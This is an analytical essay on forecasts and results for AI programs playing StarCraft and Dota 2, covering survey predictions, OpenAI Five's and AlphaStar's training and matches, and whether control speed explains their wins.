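The programs that lost to Song, and Skynet before them, could issue commands faster than any human. They lost because they attacked at the wrong time, built the wrong units or failed to detect a trick, so unlimited speed was not enough to beat a strong player.

A simple model of combat shows why. Suppose the program has P units and the human has H, every unit can always fire, and each shot damages one enemy. Better control lets each of the program's units destroy enemies e times as fast as a human's unit does. Measuring time so that a human's unit destroys one enemy per unit of time, the armies shrink at the rates

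dP/dt = −H and dH/dt = −eP

It follows that eP² − H² stays constant during the fight, and the program wins if this quantity is positive. To beat an army twice the size of its own, the program therefore needs units that are more than four times as effective as the human's. A human who manages the economy better and arrives with more units can cancel a large advantage in control. If the program has built nothing that can shoot at flying units, e is zero against mutalisks, however many commands the program issues.

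In the same model, any value of e above one wins a fight between equal armies. So if a program's economy and choice of units were as good as a professional's, even a modest advantage in control could decide most of its games. None of the programs up to 2017 came close to that standard, so their losses can't show how much speed would help a program that met it. The exhibition matches didn't include a direct test, which would have run one program at several speed limits against the same opponents.

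The programs' amateur rating already included any advantage from their speed, so their decisions were probably worse than those of a human amateur with the same rating. But a program with unlimited speed might beat professionals before its decisions were as good as theirs, so a forecaster who looked only at Song's 4–0 win could easily have overestimated how much a program still had to improve.

### Twenty-one years from beginner to professional

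Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, estimates that StarCraft programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, although the years he counts between, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart. He starts in 1998 because his impression is that from then on someone could have written a program that beat a person who had just learned the game, without using hidden information. He describes this as uncertain and bases it on private conversations with people who write tournament programs. The count ends in December 2018, when AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0.

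The starting date is weaker than the end date because it marks when someone could have written such a program, not when anyone did. Researchers had no convenient access to the game until BWAPI came out in 2009, so few people worked on the problem for roughly half of the period. The period also starts with the original StarCraft and ends with StarCraft II. The end date depends on control speed too, and Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less favourably with humans if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can.

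Progress over the 21 years was also very uneven. Programs were still at an amateur level when Song beat them in October 2017, and AlphaStar's win came less than fourteen months later. As in Go, the final improvement came from a new method, and a forecast based on the slow progress of scripted programs would have been much too late.

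## Forecasts for StarCraft from 2016 to 2018 and the arguments behind them

In May and June 2016, less than two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when a program could beat the best StarCraft II players. StarCraft programs had yet to beat even a proficient human. Over the next two and a half years, players, programmers and users of a forecasting website also made predictions, ranging from 2019 to never.

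### The 2016 survey

The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. Most worked at universities. They were experts in machine learning, but they did not need to know StarCraft to be selected.

Each respondent received four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, and only 24 people gave usable answers about StarCraft. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the StarCraft task is to win at least half of all games from a video of the screen. Its description lists four features that make the game harder for a program: continuous play, a huge action space, enemies who are partly out of sight, and long-term strategy, such as preparing a surprise attack and hiding it. The description leaves out the program's main advantage, its speed, which may have led some respondents to expect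 success later.

Twelve of the 24 gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other twelve gave probabilities for fixed years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a later survey that also re-analysed the 2016 data, give the spread of both sets of answers:

| Question | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
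| Years until a 50% chance | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 60 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 5 | 8.2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 5% | 20% | 55% | 83% | 100% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 38% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Chance within 50 years | 40% | 58% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers disagreed widely. One expected the chance of success to reach 50% by 2018, and another not until 2076. Their twelve estimates of the chance of success within ten years averaged 55%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points, so another dozen researchers from the same conferences could easily have averaged 45% or 65%.

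AI Impacts reports higher medians of 70%, 90% and 99% for the second group. Leaving out one respondent could account for the difference. The median of twelve answers is halfway between the sixth- and seventh-lowest. If these pairs were 40% and 70%, 80% and 90%, and 95% and 99%, the medians would be 55%, 85% and 97%. Removing one respondent who gave low answers would then raise the medians to the figures AI Impacts reports.

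### How 24 answers became one date

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three numbers into a continuous curve. They used the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, and gives the probability that the task is feasible within t years as

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

They used least squares to choose the k and θ that best fit each respondent's three answers, then averaged the probabilities from all 24 curves at each future date. The average reached 50% in 2022, six years after the survey.

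Fitting the same kind of curve to the median answers shows how the question's wording affected the forecasts. The first group's medians (2, 5 and 10 years) fit a curve with k = 3 and θ = 1.87 almost exactly. AI Impacts' medians for the second group fit a curve with k = 1 and θ = 8.3. The two curves reach 50% at nearly the same time, after 5 and 5.8 years, but the first leaves a 10% chance that the task takes more than ten years and the second leaves a 30% chance. With the lower medians from Zhang and colleagues, the second group's curve reaches 50% later, after about nine years.

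A gamma curve cannot represent the view that a program may never succeed, because it always approaches 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues note this limitation in their own forecasts, which use the same curves.

They also pooled the curves differently, drawing a single curve from the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ instead of averaging probabilities. They cite evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts, and it is less sensitive to extreme answers, such as the one with an even chance 60 years away. But it can produce a date that no respondent would accept. If the two curves above, with middle dates of 5 and 5.8 years, belonged to two respondents, averaging their probabilities would give 5.3 years. Taking the midpoints of their parameters (k = 2, θ = 5.1) would give about 8.5 years, which is later than either respondent's date.

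The new method did give later dates for other games in the 2016 survey. The date by which machines had an even chance of beating the best human players at the puzzle game Angry Birds moved from 2019 to 2020. The date for winning the World Series of Poker moved from about the start of 2020 to the middle of 2021, and the date for outperforming professional testers on all Atari games moved from 2025 to late 2033. A shift as large as the one for poker would move the StarCraft date from 2022 to late 2023.

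### The Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website that combines users' probability distributions for future events. Its question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* drew 258 forecasters. Their combined median was 8 August 2019, with half of the probability between 29 January 2019 and 29 July 2020.

The question resolved on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in private matches the month before. That was 196 days before the median forecast and five days before the lower quartile. The forecasters had given slightly less than a one-in-four chance that it would resolve that early, so the result was not a great surprise.

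The Metaculus users' median was about three years earlier than the survey's, but the two groups may not have disagreed. The Metaculus title refers to a professional, who need not be among the best, and doesn't mention control speed or playing from a video of the screen. The word "impressive" in the title also leaves room for judgment. Someone could consistently have expected an impressive win in 2019 and a program that met the survey's conditions in 2022. Metaculus users could also revise their forecasts as news came in, while the survey's respondents answered once, in 2016.

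### What players and programmers expected

In 2017 MIT Technology Review asked two leading South Korean players how they would do against a program of AlphaGo's quality. Byun Hyun Woo, who was 24 and had won the StarCraft II world championship the year before, didn't think a program could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He argued that StarCraft players must react quickly to things they can't foresee, which he thought AlphaGo did badly. He also argued that it was still difficult to build a program that made good decisions about both the next few seconds and the rest of the game.

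Lee Jaedong, a recently retired professional who had become a commentator, was less sure he would win. He said that programs never tire and can move much faster than people. Lee wanted a limit on the program's APM in any match. Byun opposed a limit because he thought restricting the program would defeat the purpose of the contest. He planned to win by playing unconventionally and stopping the program from scouting his base.

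Byun was therefore predicting that professionals would beat even a program with no limit on how fast it could act, which is a stronger forecast than it first seems. Lee gave no date, but he identified the advantage most likely to prove Byun wrong.

The tournament organiser David Churchill told the magazine that a program would beat professionals like these within five to ten years, or between 2022 and 2027. But he added that most Go experts would have given the same estimate for Go a month before AlphaGo appeared.

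The people building AlphaStar did not sound much more confident. According to Korzekwa, Oriol Vinyals said in March 2018 that the team was making progress but he didn't know whether its program could beat the best humans. On 3 November 2018 he showed that the program could beat the hardest built-in opponent. Asked whether people could play against it that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research". AlphaStar won its first match against a professional 39 days later. Vinyals may have been being cautious in public, but his answers are a reason to doubt that outsiders could have predicted the timing of that win to within a few months.

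After the announcement, Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues whether they had expected a program this good by then. Of the 20 people whose answers he used, eight had expected it at about that time, seven later, and one earlier. The other four had no expectation. When he weighted the answers by self-rated expertise, the average expected date was nine months after the announcement. These people already knew the result when they recalled their expectations, so their answers probably make the earlier forecasts look better than they were.

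### Whether Go was a good precedent

The simplest argument for an early date was that AlphaGo had just beaten a top human Go player, years before specialists expected it. If the same approach worked for StarCraft, programs could improve just as suddenly. Churchill concluded more modestly from AlphaGo's success that experts' estimates of "five to ten years" were unreliable and that the true date could be much earlier.

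The argument fails because AlphaGo relied on two things that StarCraft doesn't offer. AlphaGo could see the whole board, and it could try out moves on an exact copy of the position. A StarCraft program sees only part of the game, so it cannot make an exact copy. DeepMind's failure to beat the easiest built-in opponent in 2017 was also evidence against a quick repeat of AlphaGo's success, but these were only first experiments. Several years without improvement would have been much stronger evidence.

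Sceptics could point to the record of StarCraft programs. In 2017, after seven years of tournaments, Churchill rated them at a "low amateur" level. If they had improved so little in seven years, reaching professional level looked likely to take decades. This inference holds only if the slow progress was due to the game's difficulty. If progress was slow because students and hobbyists had written most of the programs in their spare time, a well-funded group could exceed the trend almost at once, as DeepMind had in Go.

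By the spring of 2017, researchers were clearly putting more effort into StarCraft. DeepMind and Blizzard had announced their joint project the previous November. Facebook had released tools for connecting learning programs to the original StarCraft, and researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba had published a learning framework for the game. The increase in effort undermined the sceptics' extrapolation, but it didn't show that the new work would succeed, because a laboratory could lose interest, or spend years on the problem and still lose to amateurs.

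The laboratories' commitment should also have affected forecasts on the Metaculus question more than answers to the 2016 survey. Survey respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to work on the task, so DeepMind's announcement should have changed their answers only if it revealed something about how hard the task was. The Metaculus question could not resolve without an actual victory, so it was much more important for forecasters to know that someone was trying.

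### Whether a program could learn the game by playing it

Self-play gives a program an evenly matched opponent and as many games as its computers can run. Forecasters who thought a lack of practice was holding programs back could therefore expect fast progress. The survey's respondents seem to have considered practice important. They forecast that it would take 17.6 years for a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, but six years for StarCraft, where the question set no limit on training. Respondents read in the survey that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life.

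StarCraft games are long, though. A hundred million games of ten minutes each add up to about 1,900 years of play, so a laboratory would need to run many games at once, and faster than real time. The argument also assumes that if a program keeps beating its earlier versions, it is getting better against people. That assumption would be false if a program improved steadily in self-play but kept losing to the same human tricks.

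A major reason to doubt that self-play would be enough is that decisions in StarCraft have delayed consequences. Suppose one opening wins 51% of games and another 50%, and a program learns only from the final results. It needs about 40,000 games, half with each opening, to tell them apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors). That is most of Lee Sedol's lifetime of play for one small choice, and a StarCraft game contains thousands of choices. But the same arithmetic also supports the optimists, because a program that plays a hundred million games can make 2,500 such comparisons, and it can learn about many choices from the same game. The delay is a decisive obstacle only if the number of games needed grows faster than a laboratory's computing budget. A program that learned good openings mainly from wins and losses would show that the number doesn't grow that fast.

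The size of the action space makes the problem worse. With about a hundred million possible actions at each step, a program that starts by acting at random will almost never build an army, let alone win with one, so it has no victories to learn from. The sceptics inferred that exploration would fail. But the total number of actions hardly matters if a program can rule out almost all of them at the start and choose among those a sensible player would consider.

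Recorded human games offered a way to do this. Blizzard's ladder produces large numbers of them, and a program can first learn to predict what a person would do in each situation, then improve through self-play. In Go, a network trained on expert games already played well without any search. But a program that imitates people may make a small mistake and reach a position that no human game contains, where it has nothing to copy. If programs trained on replays kept playing badly after their first mistakes, the recordings would have saved much less time than the optimists hoped.

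A program trained by self-play could also cycle among strategies that beat one another, and Korzekwa notes that Blizzard balances the game so that no single strategy dominates. A more pessimistic version of the argument is that StarCraft might work like rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't be exploited but wins no more often than the opponent. If so, no program could consistently beat a champion who also varied strategies unpredictably.

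The best professionals beat weaker professionals far more than half the time, which is good evidence against the pessimistic form of the argument. Much of the game must depend on how well a player carries out and adapts a plan. The milder form, that self-play would cycle through strategies without improving, was still a serious objection in 2018. To answer it, a laboratory had to show that training against varied opponents produced a program that strong players could not beat by choosing the right counter-strategy.

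### Hidden bases and deliberate deception

Byun argued mainly that a StarCraft player sees only part of the game. AlphaGo judged positions it could see completely, so on this view its success was weak evidence about a game where a player has to guess what the opponent is building. One test of this argument was whether programs could beat the best players at another game with hidden information, such as poker. The survey's respondents expected a program to win the World Series of Poker in 3.6 years, earlier than they expected success in StarCraft, so they evidently did not think hidden information alone would hold programs back for long.

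Success in poker would show that programs can handle some hidden information, but not that they can handle as much as StarCraft hides. In Texas hold 'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs, and a program can assign a probability to each. Nobody could list every base and army that a StarCraft opponent might have.

Deception is a further difficulty, because the opponent can give the program false information as well as hide the truth. Byun said that if the program scouted his buildings, he would drop his plan and do something unexpected. A player can also start a building where the enemy will see it, then cancel it. A program that has practised only against copies of itself may never have met this trick, and might respond to the false threat every time. Skynet's pursuit of a few zerglings in 2012 had shown how much harm this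 kind of mistake could do.

A program may not need to understand human psychology. When it trains against a copy of itself, self-play can reward bluffing whenever the copy adapts its play to what it sees, and can then reward the copy for becoming harder to fool. How well this protects a program against new tactics that humans invent is hard to settle by argument. Testing it would take many games against professionals who knew they were facing a machine and were free to look for tricks that worked repeatedly.

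### How much a speed limit should change a forecast

Lee Jaedong's argument for an early win holds even if most of the objections above are correct. A program that scouts badly and plans only adequately may still win if it controls its units far better than a person. Song Byung-gu's victories in October 2017 did not refute this, because the programs he beat made very poor decisions. Lee would have been wrong if a program that ran its economy well and had no speed limit still lost to professionals.

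Ratings give a rough way to put this into a forecast. Suppose that a program's decisions alone would leave it G rating points below the champion, and that its superior control is worth V points. It draws level when its decisions have improved enough for G to fall to V. A rule that removes the whole advantage makes it wait until G is zero. If better decisions add R points a year, the rule delays the program by

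V / R years

If speed is worth 600 points and decisions improve by 200 points a year, limiting the program to human speed adds three years to the forecast. At 1,200 points a year, it adds six months. Forecasters who expected slow progress therefore needed to know about the speed limit before giving a date, but it made little difference if they expected progress as fast as AlphaGo's. The calculation assumes that speed is worth the same however good the program's decisions are, but perfect control is probably worth more to a program that also brings the right army to the fight.

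In 2016 and 2017 nobody had good estimates of V or R, and forecasters didn't know what limit a future match would use. One hint came from DeepMind's 2017 experiments, in which programs acted about 180 times a minute, a rate Vinyals and colleagues considered reasonable for intermediate players. Anyone who expected DeepMind to keep that limit could discount only part of Lee's argument, because a program that never misclicks can do more with 180 actions than a person can.

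## The first wins over professionals in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2017 to 2019

In August 2017, two months before Song Byung-gu beat four StarCraft programs in Seoul, a program from the AI laboratory OpenAI beat leading professionals at Dota 2. Dota 2 grew out of a player-made map for the RTS game Warcraft III. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own spells. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march on both bases, and players kill them for gold to buy equipment. As in StarCraft, all players act at once and see only the ground near their own side's units and buildings.

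Very fast commands help less in Dota than in StarCraft, because a Dota player moves one hero and has no workers or factories to run, while a StarCraft player may have 200 units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) treats reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in Dota and actions per minute as the key measure in StarCraft.

### One against one, August 2017

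OpenAI began with a one-against-one form of Dota 2 that some tournaments include, in which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the program learned by self-play, without copying human games or searching ahead. In early May, a tester who was better than only about 15% of players was still improving faster than the program. By 8 July, the program had narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional.

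OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports results from the next month, when professionals repeatedly predicted that someone else would beat the program. On 7 August, three current or former professionals together won one of their nine games against it, and all agreed that Sumail, the top one-against-one player, would figure out how to beat it. Two days later Arteezy, another top player, lost 10–0 and said that Sumail could beat it. Sumail lost 6–0 on 10 August and called the program unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version. On 11 August the program beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's annual championship.

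Other players beat the program that same night. Valve, the game's publisher, had offered 50 prizes to people at the event who could defeat it, and htxt reports that players claimed all of them before the night was over. OpenAI let visitors play more than 1,000 games and try anything they liked. Some got a growing crowd of creeps to chase them around the map until the program's tower fell. Others bought two cheap items that made their hero faster than the program's at the start. The professionals had mostly played normal Dota, and few had more than a handful of games in which to experiment.

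The program also reacted in 67 milliseconds, while people typically need about 250 to respond to something they see. OpenAI later acknowledged that such differences matter most in one-on-one games.

### Teams of five and the losses of August 2018

In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one neural network. It was beating amateur teams, and OpenAI hoped to beat professionals at The International in August. The early games left out much of normal Dota. Both sides played the same five heroes, and nobody could become invisible, place wards (items that reveal part of the map) or fight Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. In July OpenAI lifted these restrictions and expanded the pool to 18 heroes. Many commenters had expected those additions to take another year. OpenAI also increased the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no sign that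 its play changed, but the announcement gave no win rates for either reaction time.

On 5 August the program won a best-of-three match against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. In the first two games the teams took turns choosing heroes, and the program won each in under 25 minutes. For the third, the audience deliberately gave the program an awkward set of heroes (OpenAI, 2018). The program lost that game, after initially estimating its chance of winning at 2.9%.

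Later that month the program lost both of its games at The International, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars. A third party had chosen the heroes. OpenAI had also just removed a rule that suited the program, which gave each hero its own indestructible courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. With these couriers, the program's heroes could keep receiving healing supplies and attack without pausing. The program had trained for only six days under the new rule, which gave each team one courier that opponents could kill. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not blame the courier rule and thought the program needed more training and fewer bugs. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players just* (2018) cautioned against comparing the two August events because the rules kept changing.

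Both games were close for at least the first 20 minutes. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both human teams spent some time trapping the program's heroes in situations they could not escape. The professionals had found mistakes that the program repeated, as visitors had done with the one-on-one version a year earlier.

### The win over OG and the public games

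OpenAI then kept training the same program for another eight months. Berner and colleagues list its major matches against strong players:

| Date | Opponent | Program's wins–losses | How the heroes were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players | 2–1 | In turn; by the audience in game three |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | In turn |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, Chinese stars | 0–2 | By a third party |
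| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | Fixed in two games, in turn in one |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | Fixed in one, in turn in one, same heroes on both sides in two |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | In turn in two, "reverse drafted" in one |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | In turn |

OG had won The International the previous August. When two teams are evenly matched, a given side wins 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the OG match alone was weak evidence. The twelve straight wins since October were much stronger evidence. OG was also not at its best, and Dot Esports put it 27th on the professional circuit after a long break. But the team had prepared to play a machine, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes an unusual choice of heroes, meant to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses against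 early ambushes and unpredictable play.

The match still used a restricted version of the game. Players could choose from 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and could not buy items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules determined which equipment the program bought, the order in which its heroes improved their spells, and where its courier went.

The program received about 16,000 numbers from the game at every step, including the health and position of everything its team could see. A person has to click around the map to collect the same information. Berner and colleagues think this did not significantly distort the comparison, but testing this would require games in which the program has to look for information as people do.

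The game runs at 30 frames a second. The program read every fourth frame and needed four more frames to compute an action, so it responded between five and eight frames after an event. Its average reaction time was 6.5 frames, or 217 milliseconds, which is a little faster than a typical person's in a laboratory test and probably faster than a typical person's in the middle of a game.

Coordination may have mattered more than speed. OpenAI believed the program's strength lay in teamwork, where its five networks had an advantage that a limit on reaction time does not remove. They were identical, received almost the same data, and shared part of their calculations at every step, while human teammates have to tell each other what they see and intend.

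By the time it met OG, the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, up from 10,000 years at the time of its losses. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement mainly to using eight times as much computing power for training. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days in total, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Changing the game's rules and the network during training accounted for part of that total. After the match, the team trained a second program from scratch on the final setup. In two months and with about a fifth of the computing power, it reached a win rate of over 98% against the version that beat OG.

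From 18 to 21 April OpenAI let anyone play the program, to see whether people could exploit it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. That count includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, often because it was losing. Without them the program won 99.0% of games. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams. OpenAI then retired the program. The results suggest it was hard to beat without preparation, but four days of games against mostly unprepared opponents can't show what a professional team would have found with several weeks of practice.

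### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's neural network to imitate human players, using anonymised games from the ladder. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), this was enough to beat the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of the middling gold league, in 95% of games. DeepMind's 2017 networks, which had no human games to copy, had never beaten even the easiest built-in opponent.

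The program then trained by reinforcement learning, playing games and adjusting its network so that actions that led to better results became more likely. Part of the system estimated the chance of winning from each position, which gave a baseline for judging the result. If the estimate was 40% and the program went on to win, the actions that followed had probably been better than usual, and training strengthened them. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar's estimator had access to the parts of the map hidden from the player. This improved training without giving the program hidden information during a match, because only the estimator used it.

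The remaining problem was choosing opponents. Suppose StarCraft had only three strategies: a rush, a fast expansion that puts everything into a second base, and an early defence. The table shows the chance that each strategy on the left beats each one at the top.

| | Rush | Fast expansion | Early defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Fast expansion | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Early defence | 80% | 20% | 50% |

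A program that trains only against its latest version might start by rushing, then learn to defend early, because that beats a rush. Next it learns to expand, because a defensive opponent has spent its money on fortifications, and then it returns to rushing. Each version beats the previous one 80% of the time, so the program seems to improve at every step, but after three steps it plays exactly as it did at the start. A human who knows which strategy is coming can still beat it in four out of five games.

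DeepMind countered this with a league, in which it regularly saved frozen copies of its agents (the separately trained versions of the program) as opponents. An agent therefore had to keep beating old strategies while it learned new ones. Against an equal mix of the three strategies in the example, any fixed strategy wins only half its games. An agent that scouts the opponent and always chooses the right counter would win 80%, so training against the mix favors scouting and adapting.

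A mix of old opponents helps only if it includes the strategies that people will use. If no agent in the league rushes any more, an agent can neglect its early defences without losing. DeepMind therefore gave agents different goals. Some had to beat one particular competitor, others had to beat many, and some were also rewarded for building a certain type of unit. An agent whose only goal is to beat a competitor with weak early defences is rewarded for rediscovering the rush. A frozen copy of that agent then stays in the league, so the competitor has to learn to defend again.

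In the version that later played on the public ladder, these goals became fixed roles. Main agents trained against themselves and the whole league. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agent, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the league's entire history, according to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023). DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the network trained only to imitate people, which kept the league varied, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). Starting from human play also saved time. *TStarBot-X* (2020) infers that an exploiter could become competitive with a main agent within one training period. With that project's smaller computing budget, a period of the same length took more than ten days.

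Early agents in the league favoured risky rushes, which disappeared as opponents learned to stop them. Later agents built more workers than people usually do, or sacrificed two flying units to damage the enemy's economy.

OpenAI Five managed with a simpler scheme. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the chance pᵢ of choosing it was proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current program beat it, the score fell by

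η / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions and η is a constant, 0.01. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. If the current program beats version i with probability wᵢ, the expected fall per past-opponent game is pᵢ × wᵢ × η/(N pᵢ) = ηwᵢ/N, which depends only on how beatable that version is. Versions that still won therefore kept returning as opponents.

DeepMind ran its league for 14 days, using 16 of Google's specialised machine-learning chips for each agent. Each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft. The finished program was a mix of agents in the proportions hardest for an opponent to exploit, known as a Nash distribution. For the three strategies above, the Nash distribution is a third of each.

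### Ten wins and one loss

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against Dario Wünsch (TLO), a top professional with the Zerg race. AlphaStar won 5–0, but both sides played Protoss, a race Wünsch played at Grandmaster level. After another week of training, AlphaStar played Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) on 19 December 2018 and again won 5–0. DeepMind described Komincz as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. All the games were on one map, Catalyst.

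A player no stronger than its opponents would win ten straight games about once in 1,024 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. DeepMind credited the program's decisions rather than its control speed, but many players disputed this after watching it direct its units in battle. The games covered one of the nine matchups, and neither opponent was the world's best player.

DeepMind also used a different agent in every game, drawn from the Nash distribution, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might be absent from the next. This was a sensible way to choose a team of agents, but it meant that nobody had yet played the same agent repeatedly. MaNa said afterwards that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing human opponents into mistakes.

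DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019 and broadcast one more game live. AlphaStar had played the December games through the raw interface, which has no camera. In the live game, MaNa beat a new agent that used a camera interface.

The agent relied on stalkers, mobile soldiers that shoot from a distance. MaNa loaded immortals, heavily armoured units that are strong against stalkers, into a flying transport and landed them at the edge of the agent's base. Each time the agent's army turned back to defend, MaNa picked up his immortals before it arrived and returned when it left. A good human player would probably have left a few stalkers at home or built something that could catch the transport. The agent kept marching its army back and forth while MaNa built enough immortals to attack and win.

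Each retreat made sense by itself, since the immortals would have destroyed the base if unopposed. The mistake was to keep responding the same way when the immortals kept leaving. Skynet had made a similar mistake against zerglings in 2012. AlphaStar's agents had presumably met few opponents in the league that used a transport like this, so their training did little to favor a better response.

The loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered, because it was only one game and other conditions had also changed. The live agent had trained for seven days, while the league behind the December agents had run for 14, and MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times. On DeepMind's internal ratings, camera agents were almost as strong as raw-interface agents, but those ratings came from games against other agents, which evidently did not exploit the weakness MaNa found.

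### Which arguments for long timelines survived

These wins weakened the argument from delayed consequences more than any other. OpenAI had expected that games this long would require a new kind of algorithm, perhaps one that planned at several levels, but found that an existing method worked at a larger scale. That method discounts future rewards, so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value. Early in training γ was 0.998, which halves a reward's value every 46 seconds. OpenAI later raised it to 0.9997, which halves the value about every five minutes. Berner and colleagues found that lengthening the horizon further continued to improve a trained program, up to a horizon of between six and twelve minutes.

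OpenAI made the problem easier by rewarding the program for gold, kills and destroyed towers as well as for winning. In a small experiment where the program learned only from wins and losses, it improved much more slowly but still reached at least a modest level, consistently beating a scripted opponent.

The results were less clear about exploration. OpenAI Five started from random play and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step, so a huge number of actions didn't by itself prevent learning. But OpenAI Five had extra rewards to guide it, and *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when its training began with human demonstrations. A sceptic could still doubt that a program would learn StarCraft from scratch, but a forecast about beating professionals didn't depend on that. The imitation network's 95% win rate also countered the worry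 that a program copying people would be helpless after its first mistake.

In 2017, Byun Hyun Woo predicted that machines would not beat professionals in his lifetime. If "a professional" means a player like MaNa, his prediction failed in under two years.

Forecasters could also use the Dota results to estimate roughly how quickly a program's decisions improve. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost in August 2018, which corresponds to a gain of about 1,200 Elo points in under eight months, with hardly any change in reaction time. At this pace, a rule that took away a 600-point advantage in control would delay a program by only about four months. The actual delay would probably be longer, because ratings from games between related programs tend to exaggerate progress against people, and the older version was playing under game rules it had not trained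 for.

The arguments from deception and repeated play held up better. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) concludes that ordinary self-play was not enough for StarCraft and that the league helped AlphaStar overcome this. But the league could prepare an agent only for tricks that some other agent had found, and MaNa found one that this training had not covered. Players had also beaten OpenAI's one-against-one program, described as "unbeatable", within a day once enough of them were free to experiment.

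It was also uncertain whether either method would extend to the complete game. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams, few enough for OpenAI to calculate its chances in every one before a match, while all 117 heroes would allow about 2 × 10^16. In small early experiments, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when OpenAI tried to expand the real program to 25 heroes, its play with the newer ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks, and they were not ready in time for the match against OG. DeepMind said its training could be applied to any StarCraft race, but as of January 2019 it had shown results only for Protoss against Protoss.

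## How much control speed decided AlphaStar's matches

When DeepMind announced in January 2019 that AlphaStar had won ten games against professionals the previous December, it also published measurements of the program's playing speed. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) and 678 for Dario Wünsch (TLO). It took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. DeepMind used these figures to argue that AlphaStar had won through its decisions rather than its control speed, but this view is disputed.

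AlphaStar had a lower average action rate than its opponents, but it had large advantages in short bursts of speed, in accuracy and in not having to move a camera.

### Why the averages mislead

Wünsch's 678 actions per minute (APM) overstated how many decisions he was making. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind explained that his figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and key combinations that add units to groups and remove them again. Korzekwa notes in his analysis for AI Impacts that a suitably configured computer can repeat a held-down key more than 100 times a second, or over 6,000 APM. DeepMind also acknowledged in its clarification that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions sometimes exceeded both players' in bursts.

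Komincz's action count included many commands that changed nothing. In Komincz's second game against AlphaStar, Korzekwa measured an average of 270 actions per minute (APM) for Komincz and 180 for AlphaStar, with five-second peaks of 615 and 495. Komincz reached his peaks early in the game by alternating between two hotkeys, one for his workers and one for his main building, without giving either a new order. When Korzekwa played the built-in opponent himself, he averaged 130 APM with similar pointless commands and 50 without them, and thought he had played about equally well.

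Counting effective actions per minute (EPM) removes only some of this inflation. Vinyals and colleagues report a maximum of 4,166 EPM among human Zerg players on the ladder, or 69 actions a second, which is faster than anyone can make decisions. Zerg players often hold down a key to produce many units at once, and the game probably counts every repeat as effective because each one produces another unit.

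An average also doesn't show when the commands are issued. A program that issues 150 commands a minute for nine and a half minutes, then 1,000 a minute during a decisive half-minute battle, averages only about 193 a minute.

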